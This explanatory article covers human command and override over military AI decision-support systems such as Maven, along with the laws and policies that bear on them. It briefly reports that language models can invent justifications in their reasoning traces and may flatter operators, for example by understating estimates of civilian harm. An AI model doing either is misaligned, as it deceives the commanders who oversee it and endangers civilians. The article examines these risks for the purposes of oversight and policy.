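# Human command with override over military AI decision-support systems

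## How shared control between a commander and an AI system is meant to work

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information and recommends actions to a person who decides. It may pick out vehicles in satellite pictures, rank them as targets, suggest which unit could strike each one, and send the order once a commander approves it. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) name Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the United States' Maven Smart System as examples already in use, along with systems that China is still trying out.

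Officers who speak for these systems stress that people remain in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026, during the war with Iran. People have two separate powers: command, which is the power to choose and authorise an action, and override, which is the power to reject, change or stop what the machine recommends or is carrying out. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks a target with no human decision about that target, a decision-support system formally leaves every decision to a person. How far that person's decision controls what happens is still an open question.

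### Why armed forces want decision support

Modern sensors produce far more material than people can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more drone cameras recording than analysts to watch them, and some footage was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's pictures. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

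No commander can follow a modern battle alone, and staff are scarce. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army's research laboratory, point out that commanders already depend heavily on staff officers to process and analyse information and recommend what to do. A decision-support system takes over part of that work. In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran Maven with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that this cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. The comparison is between exercises and a war, and it covers efficiency but not how often either cell picked a wrong target.

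The third pressure is time. The US military plans most of its air strikes through a 72-hour cycle, so three or four days pass between a commander's guidance and the strike. *Beyond Targeting* gives a firsthand account of General Tommy Franks's repeated frustration with that wait in the spring of 2003. A separate process handles urgent targets, but only a few at a time, because few aircraft stand by for them. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that artillery and missile units using Maven will make a thousand decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target.

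### The cycle and its four functions

Soldiers often describe fighting as a cycle that both sides repeat, each trying to complete it faster than the other. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd gave its steps as observe, orient, decide and act. Engineers who study automation use a similar division. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be at a different point on each scale, so its autonomy has to be described separately for each function.

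During information acquisition, the machine collects radar tracks, drone video, intercepted messages and the reported positions of friendly troops. During information analysis, the software interprets this data. For example, it joins two radar echoes into one track, labels a shape as a truck, or estimates where the truck will be in a minute. During decision and action selection, the machine proposes actions, usually ranked, and a human commits to one or none. During action implementation, either soldiers or a machine, such as an interceptor that steers itself, carries out the action. A human can still intervene until the point of no return. Sensors then record the result and the cycle starts again.

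Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define decision-support systems by six functions: they ingest data, generate insights for a particular user, let users build their own displays and reports, automate steps that carry out a decision, share the common picture with others, and interface directly with existing systems. Automating those steps is implementation rather than advice, so such a system can take part in everything except the choice itself, which is a broader role than the name "decision support" suggests.

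Decision automation can vary in degree. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a command-and-control simulation with several settings. At the low setting for decision automation, the operator saw a prioritised list of every possible engagement, and at the medium setting only the top three. An operator who sees only three options can refuse them all but cannot pick a fourth. Operators rated their mental workload higher when the machine automated the information, and their trust higher when it automated the decision.

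*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, follows an imagined case through these stages. Analysts ask the system for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite pictures of hidden vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians, then presents a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks again, this time limiting the options to aircraft or other assets already in place. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast, and the system flags this and updates its estimate of harm. The authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance of losing the target against the greater danger to civilians.

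When shared control works well, the humans ask questions, the system revises its answer, and the hard trade-off goes to the people who must answer for it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways still doubt that this preserves human judgment, because the system has shaped the choice before the human sees it. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) make the related argument that as software takes over more of the filtering and ranking, the human shifts from decision-maker to a supervisor who still has authority but no longer has time to reflect.

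Human staffs have always filtered and ranked information for their commanders, who are still considered to be in command. An AI system is comparable to a human staff only if the commander can trace its recommendations back to their evidence. A commander can ask a staff officer to explain the analysis behind a recommendation, but Madison and colleagues note that an AI system may be a "black box" that permits no such check. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, do answer questions in plain words. However, *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that they can also invent their justifications.

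### What a committed decision fixes

A committed decision is a human choice that authorises a specific action within stated limits and starts it. The decision specifies what the action is aimed at, which weapon or unit to use, when the action may start and end, where it may take place, and under what conditions it must stop. The machine or the crew determines the rest, such as the route, the speed, the technical settings and often the exact second of firing.

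How much control the human has depends on how tightly the decision fixes these four things. An order to hit one particular vehicle leaves the machine little to choose. An order to engage any drone that crosses a certain line within the next hour specifies only a class of objects, and the machine selects the individual targets. The human who gave that order has not decided on any particular drone, so the arrangement has become an autonomous weapon operating under human authorization.

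Limits also matter because a commander decides using the information available at that moment, which becomes outdated as the action runs. Limits let the commander plan for what might change. If the order requires the action to stop when civilians come near, and the machine can detect civilians reliably, no one needs to notice the change and intervene. Override is for changes that the order doesn't cover.

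Commanders also decide beforehand whether to use the software at all. CSET recommends that they specify when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision-support system, because AI tends to fail in conditions that differ from those in its training data.

### Approval mode, veto mode and full autonomy

In approval mode, often called "human in the loop", the machine acts only after a person says yes. In veto mode, or "human on the loop", the machine acts unless a person says no in time. Under full autonomy, it acts without waiting for a person to approve or veto.

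Approval and veto modes differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by a broken radio link, a system in approval mode does nothing, while one in veto mode goes ahead. Veto mode suits defence against a missile that will arrive in seconds, when doing nothing may be the worst outcome. Since the 1980s, the US air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis have even had an automatic setting that operators can switch on. Approval mode suits a strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, because waiting for approval does little harm.

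A mode of control applies to a single step in the cycle, so one system can combine several modes. Software may label vehicles with no human involvement, ask for approval before a strike, and then guide the weapon while a crew watches. Once a human has approved the strike and the weapon is on its way, the strike continues unless someone stops it. The system has then moved from approval mode to veto mode, even if it is described as having a human in the loop.

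*Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the "loop" wording, which it traces to control engineering, where sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the machinery. The paper argues that a decision system has no such loop because its information comes from many sources and the decision does not routinely flow back to each of them. "Monitoring" also implies that action will not normally be necessary, which poorly describes someone whose job is to judge each case. The criticism applies well to a ranked list of targets but less well to a guided interceptor, because an operator who watches one fly and can call it back is part of a control loop in the original engineering sense.

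Approval mode does not guarantee much by itself. People first demanded meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and Madison and colleagues say this demand rests on two premises. The first is that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that it is not enough for a person to press a button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is going on. A system in approval mode can fully satisfy the first premise without satisfying the second.

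### Four kinds of override

Override covers four different acts, and they are available at different times.

Rejecting an option means refusing the system's proposal before any action begins. This is the easiest override because no order has gone out and no weapon has to be stopped, although the resulting delay can still have consequences. Changing an option means keeping the proposal but altering one of its terms, such as the weapon, the timing or the size of the area. This takes more knowledge than rejection because the human has to see what is wrong and what would be better. Changes can also be made after commitment if the unit or weapon can still receive new instructions.

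Aborting stops an action already under way. It depends on factors unrelated to judgment: a working link to the weapon, a weapon that can respond to the command, and enough time before the action becomes irreversible.

Returning to manual control means that people do the tracking, choosing or steering themselves instead of the machine. This is nominally the most complete of the four overrides, but it may be the weakest in practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect that repeated deference to machine advice may erode the skill of working unaided. A cell of 20 people that does the work of 2,000 also cannot do that work by hand at the same pace. If its software fails or the commander stops trusting it, the cell can continue only by handling far fewer targets. A commander who has planned around the higher number will therefore feel strong pressure to leave the machine on.

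### Trust, bias and situation awareness

Whether people use an override well depends partly on their situation awareness, which Madison and colleagues divide into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator can have the first without the others, for instance by seeing a new symbol on a display but not realising that it concerns the target.

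Shared control depends partly on how far the commander trusts the machine. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is relying on it less than its accuracy warrants. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect automation bias particularly where a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the pace is fast. Calibrated trust matches the machine's reliability in the case at hand. For example, soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, told the developers, and worked with them to improve it. An operator who knew only the algorithm's average accuracy would have had no reason to rely on it less that day.

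The number of overrides does not measure how well calibrated a crew's trust in the system is. A crew that accepts 98 of 100 recommendations may have judged each one correctly or may not have looked at any. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and whether the crew caught them.

Trust and awareness affect each other. Misplaced trust can lower a person's situation awareness, especially when their task is to monitor an AI system. Madison and colleagues warn that such a person can unintentionally drop out of the loop and become unable to intervene effectively. People who trust the system too little make errors that it would have prevented.

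### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence and managing targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to troops. The project still includes much besides the platform, such as separate software for recognising targets automatically. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, joined the project soon afterwards and builds the platform.

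Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. By March 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field, was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun. Early that year, the US Army was preparing a standard eight-hour operator course for the system.

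The user sees a map that combines data from many sources. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. Human analysts are responsible for reviewing these labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby weapons or aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm helps by ranking the options. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems and that people moved detections between them by hand.

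Language models let users ask questions in ordinary words and find patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's model Claude had filled this role up to the time of CSIS's 2026 analysis. By then, the Pentagon had moved to drop Claude after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

On the four scales of Parasuraman and colleagues, Maven rates as highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, though humans check the labels. It is partly automated in selecting actions, since it ranks options and a person chooses. Implementation is also partly automated. Once a human has approved, Maven automatically sends the target data and fire order to an artillery unit, but the unit does the firing. The data and order go through a separate system, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the Army and Marine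 Corps use to command their guns and rockets.

Maven is not a weapon and does not steer one. In the published accounts, a person orders each strike, and Probasco describes a workflow in which the chain of command approves the request first. Maven also does not replace the 72-hour air planning cycle. Planners have done much of that work in spreadsheets and slides, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a new system for it. In the sequence CSIS describes, monitoring the effects comes directly after ordering the strike, with no step for calling the strike back. People therefore override Maven in its own interface mostly by rejecting and changing options. Whether anyone can abort a strike depends on the weapon and the unit that fires it.

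CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no measurement of either. Its sources include unpublished Palantir documents, official demonstrations and interviews with people who built the system. These are good evidence of what the software can do, but weak evidence of how well people judge while using it.

### A drone near a base

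In a hypothetical case, a radar at a military base detects a small drone that does not respond to identification signals. The decision-support system tracks it, labels it "unknown, probably hostile", and offers three ranked responses: send an interceptor to ram it, jam its radio link, or keep watching.

The commander rejects jamming because it would also cut the links to the base's own drones. The system's interceptor option places the collision above an access road, so the commander moves it to empty ground north of the fence. The committed decision is to use a single interceptor against this one track, within the next minute and only over the empty ground. The system chooses the route, the speed and the moment of impact. The interceptor takes off at once. For 30 seconds it follows instructions from the ground. After that its own seeker guides it, and the commander can no longer recall it.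 It will hit the drone about 40 seconds after takeoff.

At 12 seconds a transponder on the drone, a device that answers a coded radio query, sends a friendly reply.

| Time after approval | Reject the option | Change it | Abort | Return to manual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Yes | Yes: weapon, place or time | Nothing to abort yet | Yes: the crew can identify the drone and choose a response unaided |
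| 0 to 12 seconds | No: the commander has accepted it | Yes: new route or holding point | Yes, but no new reason to | Yes: an operator can steer |
| 12 to 30 seconds | No | Yes | Yes, and now with a reason | Yes, if an operator is ready |
| After 30 seconds | No | No | No | Only for later launches |

The friendly reply leaves 18 seconds in which an override can still reach the interceptor. In that time, the crew must reach all three levels of situation awareness. Someone must perceive the reply, comprehend that it comes from the target and not from another aircraft nearby, and project that the interceptor will soon be out of reach. Then someone with the authority must decide, and the instruction must reach the interceptor. Committing the interceptor required human approval (approval mode), but its flight continues unless someone stops it (veto mode), so the drone is lost if the crew is still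 discussing the reply at 30 seconds.

Aborting is not clearly right either, because the reply may be genuine or an enemy may have copied the signal. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, and the system makes both. It can calculate closely where the drone will be in 20 seconds, but its label "probably hostile" is a guess about somebody's intentions. A crew with automation bias may dismiss the reply because the label came first, while a crew that has seen many false alarms may abort without checking whether the reply is real. Changing the order could be better than continuing or aborting if the interceptor can circle at a holding point while the crew makes a second identification check. Manual steering would give an operator the same freedom, but a trained operator has to be at the controls within seconds.

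The commander could also have put a limit in the original order requiring the interceptor to turn away on any friendly reply. This would have stopped it at 12 seconds without anyone having to notice. But an enemy who can imitate the signal could then disable the defence.

If the system had been in veto mode from the start, it would have announced the launch and gone ahead unless someone objected. The crew would still have had 18 seconds after the reply, but they might never have examined the track. Under full autonomy, the reply would have mattered only if the designers had programmed the interceptor to respond to it. If the reply had come at 31 seconds instead of 12, none of the four overrides would have saved the drone in any mode. The crew could have radioed the drone's owner to turn it away and held back the next interceptor.

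## What laws and policies require of the human and the override

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever tools the attacker uses. National policies add requirements for particular technologies, and the best-known US policy deals with autonomous weapons. Neither the law nor these policies set out a general duty to override software. Their duties about attacks and weapons determine what an override must be able to do.

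### Article 57 and the duty to stop an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions that attackers must take to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. They may not launch an attack if they can expect that harm to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

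These duties call for different overrides. Verification is useful only if the commander can reject a target that fails it. The duty on weapons and tactics often means changing an option, for example to a smaller bomb or a later hour. Cancelling an attack requires an abort, and suspending one requires a way to hold it while people check, such as the interceptor's holding point in the example of the drone near a base. Article 57 does not mention returning to manual control, and it does not prescribe approval mode or veto mode.

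The word "feasible" limits what the law requires. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that feasible means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, and that the duty to cancel or suspend extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. On that reading, a technician who spots the mistake but cannot stop the strike has no duty to cancel it, and neither does a commander whose weapon can no longer be stopped. Weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, are lawful. But Article 57 also governs the choice of weapon, so a commander who expects civilians to move near the target may have to pick one that can be diverted after launch.

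The duty to cancel begins only when the problem "becomes apparent", so someone has to notice it. A crew that never looks at the live picture may never learn that a bus has stopped beside the target. The duty to verify partly addresses this by requiring active effort before the attack. A commander who approves a target from its label alone, with a second source open on the next screen, has hardly done everything feasible. If the same commander has ten seconds to respond to an incoming missile, relying on the label may be all that is feasible.

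Neither Article 57 nor the rest of the Protocol sets a required percentage of certainty. Under other articles, buildings normally in civilian use, such as schools, and people count as civilian when their status is in doubt. If a decision-support system shows "83 percent" beside a target, the commander still has to judge whether the remaining doubt is too much.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded in its 2005 study of customary law that the duties to verify, cancel and suspend bind all states anyway, and the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. These rules protect civilians, not the attacker's own troops, so shooting down a friendly army's drone would be a serious error but not a breach of Article 57. Article 57 also does not oblige anyone to refuse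 a strike that is lawful but unwise, and some critics fear that AI erodes this kind of restraint.

### Directive 3000.09 and the systems it leaves out

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human Command*). It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. One example is a missile that steers itself to a ship that a sailor has chosen.

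Some of the directive's rules concern override directly. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's interface easily and must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A ship's crew facing a dozen missiles may exercise that judgment by deciding when to turn the defences on. The flexibility is sensible for such cases, but it makes a breach hard to prove. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase still lacks a clear definition.

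The Pentagon can also waive the directive's safeguards. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires it to report each waiver to Congress's defence committees with a description of the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The section gives Congress no power to refuse a waiver.

Decision-support systems such as Maven are not weapons, so they fall outside the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems have escaped scrutiny because officials presume that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgment intact. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive with four requirements:

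- The chain of command names one individual as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force.
- Operators carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.
- The system keeps logs and human-readable traces of its reasoning.
- Lawyers review the system as a "means or method of warfare", the category for which Additional Protocol I already requires a legal review of anything new.

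Careful review of each target would take the most time and staff of these requirements. If the 20-person cell from the Scarlet Dragon exercises made the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders hope for, with one person handling each, a decision would get 72 seconds. To meet the requirement, an army would have to slow down or hire many more people, which would undo part of the software's benefit. Language models can also invent the justifications in their reasoning traces, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to buy systems whose traces are faithful as well as readable. They also warn that a model may give operators the answers they want, for example by making an estimate of civilian harm too low. A commander who relied on that estimate would be using a false number to judge proportionality under Article 57.

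Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need only an update, while accepting that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also update the directive and keep it, so much of their proposal is compatible with Tan's view. The practical choice is whether to widen the definition of a weapon or keep it and add separate duties for decision support. Widening it could send map displays and planning tools through a senior review designed for missiles. Separate duties would avoid that, but officials would then have to distinguish software that shapes a decision to use force from ordinary office software.

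Some policy also applies to decision support. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recounts that the Secretary of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI across the department in February 2020. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This principle covers switching off a faulty system, but it does little for an operator who faces one wrong recommendation from a system that otherwise works.

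### The Senate committee's defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting human-judgment rules into law through its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly act that authorises military spending and sets rules for the Pentagon. The rules would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and set standards for testing. They largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

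The sections are broader than the directive because they apply to military AI as well as autonomous weapons. They would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and they specify several features this involves.

| Requirement in the committee's text | Use to the human | What its value depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Someone has the job of watching | How many systems one person watches |
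| Means of intervention or termination | A way to change or abort an action | Time left before the point of no return |
| Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | A fallback when the automation fails | A crew large and practised enough to take over |
| Adequate monitoring data | A chance to notice an error | Whether the display makes the error visible |
| Records of target-selection data and logic | Evidence for an investigation | Whether the record matches what the software did |
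| Repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Warnings from other units' mistakes | Whether crews report what they caught |

Unlike a unit's acceptance rate, reports in the repository could show how the wrong recommendations that someone caught compare with those that got through.

Breaking Defense (2026) also lists standards for human judgment, prohibited uses and the incident repository among the bill's main AI provisions. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for showing that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

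LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to move the Senate bill towards debate failed on 14 July, with 46 senators against and 50 in favour, 10 short of the 60 needed. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust safeguards.

The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, include standards for networked autonomous defences against small drones (section 113) and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels (section 226). No section heading in those titles mentions human judgment, means of intervention or an incident repository. This is weak evidence that negotiators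 dropped the committee's rules, because they could appear in a later title, as the previous year's waiver-reporting rule did in Title X. The headings therefore do not establish which of the six features survived, and the table describes what a committee wanted rather than what the law requires.

Governments have agreed on even less with each other. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to a particular meaning of "involved", which could describe an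 officer who investigates every target or one who watches a countdown.

### Meaningful human control or meaningful human command

Ekelhof (2019) and Eklund (2020), as summarised by Hepworth and colleagues, identified four elements that recur in definitions of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. First, operators must have enough training and information to make informed decisions. Second, they must have the time and ability to intervene effectively. Third, the system must be predictable and reliable as a result of extensive testing by engineers. Fourth, an accountability framework must cover the system from design to retirement.

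In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) want to extend meaningful human control to decision support. They start from the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, under which people must be able to assess whether a weapon will attack only legitimate military targets and to intervene when necessary. With decision support, they argue, the main danger is that false information reaches the person who decides. They propose a parallel requirement that decision-makers be in a position to assess whether what the machine perceives is true, form a considered judgment of its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. They hold that existing international law can already support such a requirement.

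Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with *meaningful human command*. They model it on mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies profess. The commander states the purpose, the outline of the method and the desired end state, sets how much risk is acceptable, and trusts subordinates to choose the means. A machine would likewise act autonomously within the commander's intent. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, had in mind the more specific idea of advance control directives, which are bounded instructions for a range of situations, modeled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

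The two proposals differ first in how they view the machine. Amoroso and colleagues see it as a tool that can fail in ways a person would not. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition software have found inputs that defeat the software but not a human viewer. A human can therefore act as a fail-safe, provided that they actually examine the output. Hepworth and colleagues treat the machine as an active member of a team, but they are cautious about how far machines can satisfy the principles of mission command. They answer "yes" for risk acceptance, "no" for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. A commander may gain confidence in a machine's behaviour, but the machine does not trust the commander in return. Mission command relies on trust because no order covers everything, so the lack of mutual trust weakens the analogy between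 a machine and a team member at its most important point.

They also disagree about time. Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as a test case. A missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more time to think. But a single false alarm could be catastrophic, and a system with an excellent average record can still raise one. Someone has to check the alarm, which takes longer when the software gives no explanation for it. If the software saves three minutes but adds four minutes of checking, leaders lose a minute. This argument holds only if the software's alarms take longer to check than those from older equipment, which analysts would also have to confirm. Amoroso and colleagues measure neither the time saved nor the checking time added.

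Hepworth and colleagues have the opposite worry, that human supervision takes too much time in a fight where each side tries to decide faster than the other. They see little point in buying autonomous machines and then restricting them so closely that the autonomy is useless. An enemy will also jam radio links, so a system that needs a continuous connection to its operator is fragile, while a system that carries out a stated intent can continue without one.

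That is a strong argument about machines beyond radio range, but under the command model, a commander who loses the link can no longer change or abort the action, and only the limits in the original order remain. Under Britain's reading of Article 57, the commander's duty to cancel also lapses, because cancelling is no longer possible. The commander then has to satisfy the law beforehand, by choosing a suitable weapon and setting tight enough limits. An order to search one empty valley for ten minutes could meet that requirement, but an order to search a town for a day probably could not. The Senate committee's text is closer to the control model because it includes a means of intervention and monitoring data.

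Extended control addresses the more relevant problem for decision-support systems. A machine can follow a commander's clear intent exactly and still hit the wrong building if the intelligence behind that intent was wrong. Delegating execution does not correct that error. The proposals can also be combined in one attack, with careful checking before approval and delegated execution within tight limits afterwards.

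Amoroso and colleagues suggest three measures to make their version work. Interfaces should slow people down where the stakes are high and flag likely overreliance. Armed forces should define who is responsible for what in design, deployment and operation. Training should teach scepticism about the software as well as how to operate it. They would prefer to put these measures in a treaty or, failing that, in national doctrine and military manuals. Officers who bought the system for its speed will resist slower interfaces. The paper reports no trials of the three measures.

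### Who answers for a bad recommendation

Suppose software labels a clinic as a command post, an analyst passes the label on, a commander approves a strike, and patients die. The software has no legal responsibility. The questions are whether the state broke the law and whether any person committed a crime, and the answers can differ.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it cannot transfer that responsibility to a program or its vendor. Despite the deaths, the state may not have breached Article 57 if the staff took every feasible precaution and the mistake was reasonable. But if a current map would have shown the clinic and nobody looked, the state has failed in its duty to verify, whatever confidence score the software gave.

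Criminal liability depends more on what the individual intended and knew. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch one knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who honestly believed the label would normally lack that intent or knowledge. Courts also judge commanders on what they could know at the time. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needless destruction in northern Norway because he had acted on the situation as it appeared to him. Commanders can be guilty when they fail to prevent subordinates' crimes that they should have known about, but software is not a subordinate that can commit a crime.

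A leader who knows that the system is often wrong is harder to excuse. Citing press reports that Israel accepted a system whose target lists were wrong in about 10 percent of cases, Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking impermissible targets. They therefore hold the state responsible and say individuals may be too. But an error on a list becomes an unlawful attack only if nobody catches it. If 10 of 100 names are wrong and reviewers remove 9 of them, one wrong attack remains, whereas approving every name leaves ten. Legal responsibility therefore depends heavily on the quality of the human check, and a commander who sets a pace at which nobody can check is in a worse legal position than the analyst who had to keep up.

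A similar mistake between states could start a war. A government that honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack may respond with force and call it self-defence. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake excuses the use of force, and Amoroso and colleagues consider the question especially troubling when the belief comes from an AI nuclear warning system.

Incentives inside an organisation can discourage operators from using the override even when the law is clear. An operator who rejects a recommendation takes personal blame if the rejection goes wrong, while one who accepts it can blame the AI. Amoroso and colleagues take this point from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI ethics. The law does not allow this excuse, because accepting a recommendation is also a decision, but an officer may worry more about promotion than about the remote prospect of a tribunal.

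The proposed remedies conflict to some extent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person to be accountable for each engagement, which stops everyone from blaming someone else. But that person could become a scapegoat for a system and a tempo that others chose. Amoroso and colleagues want responsibilities spelled out along the whole chain, which is fairer but can leave each person with only a small share. Hepworth and colleagues deny that autonomy creates a gap in responsibility, because human decisions always lead up to a deployment. They are right about those decisions, but it does not follow that any one person did something a court would punish.

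### How far the Pentagon follows its own guidance

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for putting its ethical principles into practice. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and AI Office sets the policy, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. GAO reports that the department had 378 AI use cases in February 2026 and that the central office had problems with collaboration and staffing. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026.

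The priorities above that office had also shifted. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI officer, who had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, under the research and engineering branch. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy that puts speed first and calls for an "AI first" force. It redefines responsible AI to include using models without vendor restrictions that might limit lawful military use. GAO recommended that the AI office set clear roles and a meeting schedule for its forum on responsible AI and address its staffing needs. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out its earlier recommendations on similar AI issues.

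GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), respondents in four cases said no requirements for their project matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials said projects do not always closely follow the guidelines.

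Results from ten selected projects cannot establish the failure rate across all 378. The presence or absence of a matching requirement in a project's paperwork also does not establish whether its stop button works well. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying for override, because an operator cannot correct a decline in accuracy that nobody is tracking.

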